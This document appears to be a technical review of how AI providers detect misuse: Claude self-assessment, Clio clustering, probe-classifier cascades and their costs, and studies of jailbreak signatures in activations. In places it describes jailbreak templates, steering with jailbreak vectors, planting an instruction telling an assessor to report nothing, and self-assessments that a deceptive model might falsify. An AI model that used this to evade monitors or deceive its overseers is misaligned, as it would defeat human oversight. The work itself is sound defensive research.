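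However, Claude learns most of the policy through training. According to ifeng, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked through the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. A second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This stage scored Claude on the format of its assessments, whether it flagged the right conversations, its categories and subcategories, its recording of refusals, and how closely its priorities matched the stronger model's. Claude therefore doesn't have to reread the rules for every conversation, but a major change to them would presumably require new training.

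Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment agreed with a stronger prompted classifier 78% of the time overall and 94% of the time for high-priority conversations. This comparison has the same weakness as testing a probe against a text model's labels, because misuse that self-assessment catches and the classifier misses is scored as a false positive.

The 1% false-positive rate in that comparison would also produce many flags. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. Reviewers would need the priority score or some other way to narrow the list.

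According to ifeng, Anthropic does this partly by grouping the flags by organisation every night and sending its safety staff the accounts with several serious flags in one day. If false flags were independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations would have about a 0.1% chance of collecting three or more. They probably aren't, because a legitimate security tester may trigger the same mistake all day. The permission note should help with those accounts.

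Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. In one case that ifeng describes, an API customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic submitted evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led investigators to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which fraudsters build up a victim's trust before taking their money. These cases are better evidence of practical value than the agreement figures, though they don't show how much misuse the method missed.

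The results also support the argument that text-based detection improves with the underlying model. ifeng reports that in a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Recall on cyberattacks or fraud also barely fell when Anthropic removed examples of that harm type from the training data.

### Can a jailbroken model judge itself?

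O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the model the attacker has just fooled. A small, separate moderation model may be worse at interpreting the conversation, but the persona or pretext that worked on the main model has not already worked on the monitor. An attacker could also add an instruction to the prompt telling the assessor to report nothing unusual. The same instruction could work on a separate monitor that reads the prompt, but the attacker would then have to fool two models.

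A model can fail to refuse a request and still recognise that the request was harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", which roughly means that they answer some requests they would classify as harmful if asked. That is a defect in a chatbot, but self-assessment can exploit it, because it involves asking the model directly whether a request is harmful.

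Self-assessment works less well against determined attackers. As a live filter, it lowered their success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to ifeng. Attackers can see when a live filter catches them, so they can keep revising the prompt until it passes. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, so attackers get no feedback, but a jailbreak that happens to work on both the answer and the assessment will still go unrecorded.

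Claude may also miss the same things as the stronger model it learned its assessments from. A model that had learned to deceive people could give false assessments too, but this matters less for ordinary jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary, than for monitoring the model's own misconduct.

O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's output can't bypass. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe self-assessment as an additional layer of defence. It seems well suited to finding misuse that other monitors miss, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a conversation was safe.

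### Grouping conversations without preset labels

All the monitors described so far detect something their operators specified in advance. Text can also be sorted without preset labels. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into groups, and a language model gives each group a title and description.

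K-means starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. This reduces the sum

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*(*i*)‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the vector for conversation *i* and *μ*(*i*) is the centre of its group. Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

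Clio exposed abuse that nobody could have recognised from one conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together. In another case, Clio found, without any training examples, that many accounts were using an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. This is close to what triage needs from an attack family, which is a shared technique that links accounts and leads to an investigation.

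Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where these ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

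The method is poor at finding rare cases, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, and the k-means sum helps explain why. Suppose one more centre is available. Splitting 10,000 ordinary conversations into two equal groups, with centres a distance δ apart, lowers the sum by 10,000 × (δ/2)², or 2,500δ². Giving the centre to one extreme conversation, at distance *d* from its group's centre, lowers the sum by only about *d*². The extreme conversation gets its own group only if *d* is more than 50 times δ. A single request for help with a biological weapon could easily end up in a large group of biology questions.

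Summaries can also be grouped by account. In hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic uses to monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks, a model summarises each interaction and then looks for patterns across the summaries. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested this approach on a computer-using Claude 4 Sonnet agent. It improved detection with both monitors tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the improvement was larger with the newer model.

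Grouping by account requires the provider to see the data and link it to customers. For general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts and removes descriptions that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such a system despite these protections. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

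Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep any of their conversations. In November 2026 the company released a public test version of a tool for these customers. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

Whether grouping by text can reveal attack families depends on what the summaries preserve. Summaries of the user's task would group a role-play request for malware with other malware requests, by type of harm. To group by technique, the summaries would have to describe the disguise and omit the subject. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a similar approach to monitoring AI agents. Its summariser writes about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why, omitting project-specific details so that the same action in two software projects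 produces nearly identical summaries. A provider could write equivalent instructions for jailbreaks, but Clio's 94% accuracy was for topics and doesn't show how well summaries would separate techniques.

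## The case for combining them, and what monitoring costs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that a text monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of every exchange. Nearly all of the extra computation would go to checking harmless conversations. A cascade avoids most of it by using a cheap monitor to select which cases the expensive one reads.

Probes are an obvious choice for the low-compute stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation, and the paper proposed using them as an initial filter. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, probes and a model-based reviewer are followed by an investigative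 agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Two thresholds

Google DeepMind tested a cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt, and the operator sets two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one. A language model reads the rest and decides whether to flag them.

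The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to defer every prompt that scores within a fixed distance of the probe's usual cut-off. The Gemini team did better by setting the two thresholds separately, trying pairs of values on validation data and keeping those with the lowest error for a given cost. Separate thresholds make sense because some mistakes matter more than others. In the team's error measure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so flagging a prompt without deferring it may require a much more decisive probe score than accepting one.

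On that measure, the team's preferred probe had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, had 2.04%. Deferring to Flash on 8% of prompts brought the error below that of either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, because deferring 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, if every prompt cost the same to read. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

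A gain is at least plausible, because the two monitors have different weaknesses.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that escalate over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Past the best setting, deferring more prompts to Flash raised the error, presumably because Flash's verdicts began to replace correct ones from the probe. Flash also did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team's estimate left out the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answered.

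The lower threshold is the cascade's weak point. Flash missed far fewer of the attacks disguised as narratives than the probe did, but it never receives a narrative that the probe accepts for scoring below that threshold.

### Where the computation goes

Anthropic's earlier cascade consisted of two language models. A small screening model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a main classifier, which was about three times as large and as expensive. If running the main classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

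1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The screening model accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, so making the main classifier more efficient or using it less would reduce the total only slightly. Halving the share of exchanges sent to the main classifier would lower the total to 0.38. If the main classifier added nothing to the total, it would still be 0.33.

A probe removes nearly all of the compute needed for screening, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In the newer system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that the earlier main classifier used. On average, this takes about 0.055 times the compute of running that classifier on every exchange. The earlier system's figure was 0.43, roughly eight times as much, which matches the eightfold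 saving they report. If the probe had escalated 10% of exchanges, as the earlier screening model did, the saving would have been a little over fourfold, so the rest comes from escalating fewer exchanges.

The table compares Anthropic's systems, with the cost of its older pair of input and output classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
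| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Screening model, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall from 150 to 3.5 is the fortyfold saving in computation that Cunningham and colleagues report over the exchange classifier. Cascading produced only part of it, because an updated main classifier, with a more efficient pipeline for running it, cut computation threefold by itself. The first published version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to serve the model. If the older pair in the table added about that much, the newest system adds less than 1%.

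The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with the system running in the background. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so only about one escalated exchange in 110 was flagged. A probe with that many false alarms would be useless for blocking answers on its own, but it works well as a filter because a mistaken escalation only leads to one extra reading.

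How much compute a cascade saves depends on the traffic and the escalation threshold. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, Anthropic's probe and text classifier together did better than the text classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. In production, the cascade escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so it uses about an eighteenth of the compute the text classifier would need alone.

The monitor that uses less compute can screen for topic instead of jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that begins with a fast classifier for whether the content is related to biology. This kind of filter has to escalate all biology questions, including students' questions about cell division. But unlike a filter for suspicious wording, it gives reviewers a rough harm type before any monitor that needs more compute has run.

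### When the monitors make different mistakes

For exchanges that the probe escalates, Anthropic's final system combines both monitors' raw scores:

*s* = 0.55 *s*(probe) + 0.45 *s*(text).

If the probe's score is +4 and the text classifier's is −2, the combined score is +1.3, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative one from the text classifier.

Averaging scores works best when the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in both scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The error in their equally weighted average then has variance

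σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two monitors' scores removes only 5% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 35% if the correlation is 0.3. A second monitor that makes the same mistakes as the first therefore uses more compute but adds almost no accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that their probe and text classifier make more independent errors than a pair of text classifiers does, because the probe and classifier scores are less correlated. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two monitors rank the same exchanges. A low correlation alone would be weak evidence, since random scores would correlate even less. The better evidence is that adding the probe to the Haiku-based text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while adding a second text classifier helped only modestly and took more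 compute. They tuned the weights for combining the scores on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

For triage, it matters more whether the monitors share false alarms. The earlier hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its text monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The operator now adds a probe that screens every exchange first. It passes 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones to the text monitor, which makes the final decision.

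If the probe's errors are independent of the text monitor's, the cascade flags 88 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 15%, but the cascade misses two more attacks. If the probe instead forwards every harmless exchange that the text monitor would wrongly flag, the operator still saves most of the computation, but reviewers get about 10,000 false flags, as before.

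Anthropic's correlations come from attempted jailbreaks, so they don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Since the monitors were trained on similar data, both may well flag a chemist's legitimate question about a toxic compound. If so, a cascade would reduce computing costs much more than it would shorten the review queue.

### Little arithmetic, noticeable delay

Alfano and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model it monitors, Reflection AI's Beam, uses 23 billion parameters for each token, or 46 billion operations at the usual estimate of two per parameter. The probe therefore adds about 0.0015% to the model's arithmetic.

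A text monitor that follows a long session closely needs far more computation than the probe, partly because it keeps rereading the same text. If a 20,000-token session is divided into 20 equal passages, and the monitor reads each passage along with everything before it, it reads 210,000 tokens in all. Even if it reuses stored results for 85% of them, the rate that Alfano and colleagues assume, it must process 31,500 tokens afresh. For Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, that takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The probe needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰, so the monitor needs nearly half a million times as many.

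These estimates cover only arithmetic, not the delay users experience. A server must also move activations to the probe, schedule the probe's work alongside the model's, and perhaps hold back each token until its score arrives. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues measured the delay by running Beam with up to 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in serving a model. The software released each token only once it had a score.

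With 64 users and the probe sharing one of Beam's GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less output per second than without a probe. The median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time to finish a response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds.

Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the median response still took 3.50 seconds. Output per GPU also fell by about 20%, because 99.4% of the original output was divided among five GPUs instead of four. Sharing the original four GPUs is therefore much cheaper, unless one scoring GPU can serve several copies of the model. In the tests, each copy that used a separate scoring GPU had its own.

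A cascade also delays some exchanges and not others. If a language model takes two seconds to check an exchange and the probe escalates 5.5% of them, the average added delay is only 0.11 seconds, but about one exchange in 18 is delayed by the full two seconds. Most of that delay would affect users who ask legitimate questions in sensitive fields. A provider that needs the language model's verdict only for later review can avoid the delay by sending the answer immediately.

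### Making generation wait, and deciding what happens on failure

Khatri's software, Undercurrent, can run a probe inline, which pauses generation until the result is ready, or asynchronously, on copies of the activations while generation continues.

The delay from inline probes is roughly

Δ = Σ *m*(*t*_copy + *t*_probe),

added up over all the inline probes, where *m* is the number of activation vectors a probe reads at each step, *t*_copy is the time to copy one vector and *t*_probe is the time to score it. Khatri measured probe times on a laptop running GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A probe with one hidden layer took about 0.16 milliseconds per vector. Eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the laptop needed to generate one. The percentage would not carry over to a commercial service. GPUs generate tokens much faster than a laptop's processor,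 so the same probe time would make up a larger share of each step, and Khatri makes no claim about the overhead there.

Commercial servers also process many users' requests together in batches. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, an inline probe that makes the server wait for one request delays every other request in the batch. vLLM checks for cancelled requests only between steps, so the model produces at least one more token after the probe flags a request. Khatri recommends asynchronous probes, or inline probes without a timed wait, for servers with many simultaneous users.

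Asynchronous probes can fall behind the model. Undercurrent places the copied activations in a queue of limited length, and the operator decides what happens when the queue is full. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long to score a token as the model took to generate it. When the software discarded the overflow, generation ran at normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. Making the model wait let the probe process all of them but slowed generation by 53%.

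Lost activations could greatly affect how well a probe recognises attack families. The probe might identify role-play from any part of a long conversation but miss an encoded request if the encoded string was in the overflow.

An inline probe can also crash or take too long. The operator can set a time limit and choose what happens if the probe fails or exceeds it. A system that fails open continues the answer as if the probe had found nothing, while one that fails closed stops the answer. Khatri suggests failing open for probes that monitor quality, and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. Under heavy load, which an attacker may have caused, failing open lets exchanges through unmonitored, and failing closed turns a slow probe into an outage for legitimate customers. Undercurrent therefore counts consecutive failures and, after five by default, stops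 applying the timed fallback and warns the operator.

A probe that only labels attack families can safely fail open if a separate monitor does the blocking. A missing label makes a reviewer's job harder but doesn't release a harmful answer.

### Costs outside the figures

The savings above leave out the cost of labelling the training data. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on about a million passages from 52,387 conversations, and labelling each passage took several calls to a language model. At three calls per passage, that would be over three million calls. The probe was still improving when the data ran out, so a developer who wants more accuracy has a reason to pay for more labels.

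A provider can reuse the old labels when refitting a probe for a new model, but the new model has to process the training data again. With Alfano and colleagues' training set, that would be another 2.1 billion tokens. Developers may also need to repeat the search for a good design. Alfano and colleagues considered 648 configurations across six types of probe, and the Gemini team trained each of its probes from 100 random starting points and kept the best. Training one probe takes very little compute, but the total grows quickly for a provider with several models and a separate probe for each harm type. Khatri warns that a probe may become less accurate on a new version of a model, so the provider has to test it again before relying on it.

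Activations can take up far more storage than text. A vector of 5,120 numbers takes up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so one layer's activations for a 20,000-token session would fill about 205 megabytes, compared with perhaps 80 kilobytes for the text. Undercurrent avoids the problem by logging the size and type of each set of activations but not its contents.

A probe adds almost no compute only if it runs while the model is handling the exchange, because it can then reuse activations the model is already producing. This limits what activations can contribute to incident response. Suppose analysts discover a new attack family and want to know whether anyone used it last month. If the provider has kept only the text, they can run a text monitor on it straight away. To use a probe, they would have to run the old conversations through the original model again, which removes most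 of the compute saving.

Making the monitor forty times cheaper to run doesn't reduce the time reviewers spend on flagged exchanges. If it flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges a day, reviewers would have 5,000 flags to check, which would take about 167 hours a day at two minutes each.

### What a family label would add

The cost figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI don't include identifying the attack family, because their monitors score only harm. The computation needed for that step can still be estimated.

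Adding family scores to a probe that already runs would take little extra computation. Alfano and colleagues' probe summarises the conversation so far in 128 numbers. Computing seven family scores from that summary would need about 1,800 operations per token, compared with the 690,000 the probe already uses. Most of the work would be in producing the thousands of matched examples needed to train and test the scores, and in refitting the scores for every new model.

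A language model can also name jailbreak families with little compute, because it has to read only the flagged exchanges. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the text classifier reads 5.5% of traffic, and the system flags 0.05%. If naming the family takes as much compute as one more classification, doing it for every flagged exchange adds less than 1% to the text classifier's compute. A model that needs twenty times as much compute would add about 18%.

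Saving money is therefore a much weaker reason to use probes for naming families than for detecting harm. Detection covers all traffic, which is expensive to check with a language model, but families usually need to be named only for a small queue of flagged exchanges, where running one is inexpensive. Family scores from a probe would still save money if the provider wanted to label every exchange, for instance to look for a campaign among conversations that no monitor had flagged. They could also help a cascade choose between several specialised text monitors before any had run. For ordinary triage of flagged cases, a provider would need a different reason to use activations, such as a probe that names the family more accurately than a language model reading the same exchange.

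## Whether attack families can be told apart in activations

Researchers have two competing hypotheses about what jailbreaks do inside a model. The first is that each technique changes the activations differently, so role-play shifts them in one direction and encoding shifts them in another. A provider could then store an identifying activation pattern, or signature, for each attack family. The second is that successful jailbreaks share one mechanism, such as weakening the model's internal representation of harm. A single probe could then detect that change whatever the technique, but attack families would be harder to tell apart because they would all produce it.

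### Jailbreak vectors from paired requests

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models. Most of these types are fixed templates, so they are narrower than attack families. For example, the AIM template is an instruction to play an amoral character created by Machiavelli, and another template is a request for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic.

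They paired each jailbreak prompt with the plain request inside it. For the publisher's chatbot, a pair would be the plain request for the novel's ending and the librarian scene. They took the activations at the last token of each instruction, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

Δ*a* = *a*(jailbreak) − *a*(plain).

Averaging these differences over all the requests gives the type's jailbreak vector, *v*. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing, so most of the topic's effect should cancel out.

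Ball and colleagues plotted the differences with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Prompts of the same type formed clear clusters, even those from GCG, an automated search that finds a different near-gibberish suffix for each request. On the two Vicuna models, related types also lay close together, with evil personas in one area and fictional writing tasks in another. This pattern was weaker on the other two models, Qwen and MPT.

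The clustering by type is weak evidence that activations distinguish attack families. Most types reuse a template word for word, so prompts of the same type share nearly all their text, and a simple text search could sort them too. The grouping of related types on Vicuna is more relevant, but that finding comes from looking at a plot.

Next, Ball and colleagues tested whether one jailbreak type's vector could also stop jailbreaks of other types. For 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, they subtracted a single type's vector from the activations at every token. The table shows the percentage that still succeeded, averaged over all types.

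| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Short style rules | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Wikipedia article with title | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random vector | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Subtracting nearly any of the jailbreak vectors from a model's activations stopped nearly every type of jailbreak. Random vectors of the same length also stopped some jailbreaks, but sometimes only by garbling the answer. When Ball and colleagues instead added a jailbreak vector on Vicuna 13B, 34% to 83% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with 3% for a random vector.

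They conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. That doesn't rule out distinct traces, as the angles between the vectors show. The cosine of two vectors measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part *c* and a part *u* peculiar to its type, with all these parts perpendicular and every *u* equally long. The cosine between two types is then

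|*c*|² / (|*c*|² + |*u*|²).

A cosine of 0.5 means that half of each vector's squared length comes from a shared component, *c*, and half from a component specific to the jailbreak type, *u*. Subtracting any one of the vectors could then stop every type of jailbreak, because they all share *c*, and *u* could still identify the technique.

The part the vectors share may be the difference between refusing and answering rather than a common mechanism. Ball and colleagues built vectors only for jailbreaks that often worked, so in many pairs the model presumably refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. That difference would appear in every vector, whatever the technique, and subtracting it would push the model back towards refusal.

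### Evidence that the mechanisms differ

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that different attack methods exploit different features. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed. When the same methods appeared in training and testing, accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three. They then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. They allow that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not find.

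The poor transfer may instead occur because a probe predicts success partly by identifying the attack method, which wouldn't help with a method absent from its training data. On one model, the method would be a useful cue because one method succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median method succeeded 26% of the time. If this explanation is right, the poor transfer doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. It would suggest that activations reveal which method an attacker used, although the text of the prompt may reveal it just as well.

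Attack families may differ in how they affect directions they all share. *HARC* (2026) measured three attacks along two such directions, one associated with harmfulness and the other with refusal. A persona attack called DAN activated the harm direction and suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the reverse, and an attack that hides the request in code suppressed both. These patterns would be useful signatures if they held for whole families, but *HARC* tested only one attack from each. Two directions also allow only four combinations of high and low, and a plain harmful request would probably take the remaining one, high on both.

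*HARC* therefore fits neither hypothesis neatly. *Attention Slipping* (2025) is closer to the second. In four models, it found that an optimised suffix sharply reduced attention to the harmful part of the prompt, and it presents this as a universal feature of jailbreaks. A monitor could use the loss of attention to detect an attack, but if the loss is universal, it would not identify which technique was used.

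### Clusters without the plain request

In November 2026, Dang, Zhang and colleagues published plots in *TERM* of Llama 3.1 8B's activations for seven jailbreak families. They took what the model's twelfth layer added to the residual stream at each generation step, averaged it over at most eight steps and scaled the result to length one. They did not subtract the activations for a plain request.

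Some attack families formed fairly distinct clusters, but others overlapped with one another or lay close to harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. No single region of activation space contained all the jailbreaks.

Dang and colleagues warn that the plots are qualitative and do not measure how separable the families are in the original activations. Their PCA plots reduce each activation vector from 4,096 dimensions to three. Groups that separate cleanly in a PCA plot also separate in the full space, but groups that overlap in the plot may still separate along a direction it omits. Their other plots use t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but can distort the distances between clusters.

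Some of the overlap may come from the labels. Jailbroken is a mixed family that includes role-play and encoding, while AIM and Cipher use those same techniques but are labelled as separate families. The clusters may also partly reflect the model's behaviour, because the measurements come from the start of its answer. If the model refused most prompts from one family and answered most from another, that difference alone could separate the two.

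### Few studies measure family structure

No published study appears to have measured how often a classifier using activations picks the right attack family from several, or how closely clusters of activations match family labels. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) classifies prompts only as jailbreak or benign and leaves additional attack families to future work.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this distinction in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that each goal appeared in several framings and each framing with several goals, producing 6,269 prompts. A framing might be a film script or a friend asking a trusted adviser for help. They then trained a small network to turn each activation vector into two shorter vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training made framing vectors more similar when prompts shared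 a framing, made goal vectors more similar when prompts shared a goal, and penalised overlap between the goal and framing vectors.

To check the separation, they calculated η², the share of the variation in a vector that a set of labels explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

The table gives the results for the framing vector.

| Model | Explained by framing | Explained by goal |
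|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Framing is detectable in all four models, but the goal explains nearly as much of the variation in the framing vector as the framing does, even though the network was trained to separate the two. The η² values should also be compared with chance. With *k* groups and *n* prompts, random noise gives an expected η² of (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so 500 framings spread over 5,000 prompts would score about 0.10 by chance. Because the labels are individual framings, the figures don't show whether framings from the same family, such as role-play, have similar vectors. Farzam and colleagues use the framing vector to detect jailbreaks and do not try to identify the technique.

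The cosine similarity between attack families' vectors doesn't show how accurately attacks can be classified by family, so accuracy has to be measured directly. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified three kinds of failure in medical answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the three kinds were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.82, yet the right kind could be identified from activations 51.5% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a random control. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average cosine was only 0.34, but accuracy was lower, at 46.9%. Accuracy also depends on how widely individual examples scatter around each kind's average.

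There is a published accuracy figure for sorting jailbreaks by their text, but it is weak evidence. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 80% for every type of jailbreak, with a separate classifier trained for each type using BERT, a small language model from 2018. However, ethical appeals made up only 10 of the 272 labels in the data, so a classifier that never assigned that label would have been right nearly all the time.

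### Assigning a family, or none

If the signatures exist, an operator can compare each new input with all of them and assign it to the family with the highest cosine, or label it "unknown" if that cosine is below a threshold. For example, two signatures might be A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). Every vector in this example has length one, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

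An input at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.80 with A and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with B, so the operator assigns it to B. An input at (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.60 with A and 0.28 with B. With a threshold of 0.5, both are too low, so the operator labels the input unknown.

The overlap between signatures complicates this. A and B have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, at the top of the usual range in Ball and colleagues' study. An input halfway between them, at about (0.89, 0.45), has a cosine of 0.89 with both, so it easily passes the threshold but fits both families equally well. Requiring a gap of at least 0.1 between the two best cosines would label this input unknown and keep the first input, which has a gap of 0.16, in B. That rule would also reject many attacks that really combine A and B, so an operator might prefer to report both labels.

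A new family would cause a similar problem if its average vector had a cosine of about 0.5 with every stored signature, as the known types have with one another, because it would then fall at the threshold. The operator could reduce this problem by subtracting the average of all the signatures before making comparisons, which removes much of what they share.

In a different field, rejecting unfamiliar inputs by distance has worked better than rejecting them by classifier confidence. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) sorted encrypted internet traffic by application and tested the classifier on applications absent from its training data. At thresholds that accepted the same share of known traffic, a rule based on distance to the nearest known class wrongly accepted 34% of the unknown traffic, while a rule based on the classifier's highest probability wrongly accepted 61%.

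The same study found that training that spreads the known classes apart makes them easier to tell from one another, but also makes an unknown input more likely to land near one of them, because the known classes then cover more of the space. A developer who trains a probe to separate seven jailbreak families could therefore make it worse at recognising an eighth as new.

Classifying prompts by their distance to stored examples can be nearly as accurate as using an ordinary classifier when the classes are known. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared the two methods after training that moved harmful and benign prompts further apart. The distance method was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on two benchmarks and 1.8 points less accurate on a third. Telling seven overlapping families apart would be harder than this task, which had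 only two classes, harmful and benign.

### What a live service lacks

Ball and colleagues had each request both with and without the jailbreak, so they could subtract the plain request's activations from the jailbreak's. A live service receives only the jailbreak, so it can't remove the request's topic from the activations this way.

Suppose an activation vector has four numbers. The first two represent the topics malware and fraud, the last two represent the techniques role-play and encoding, and topics are represented three times as strongly as techniques.

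- Malware through role-play is (3, 0, 1, 0).
- Fraud through role-play is (0, 3, 1, 0).
- Malware through encoding is (3, 0, 0, 1).

The vectors for the two role-play prompts have a cosine of 0.1, while those for the two malware prompts have a cosine of 0.9. Grouping the vectors by similarity would therefore sort the prompts by harm type. Subtracting the matching plain request's vector, (3, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 3, 0, 0), from each prompt's vector would make the two role-play vectors identical and leave the encoded prompt's vector perpendicular to them.

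A provider could get the missing half of the pair by asking a language model to write out the plain request, then running that request through the guarded model. This takes extra computation, and a language model that can work out the plain request from the disguised one could probably also name the technique directly.

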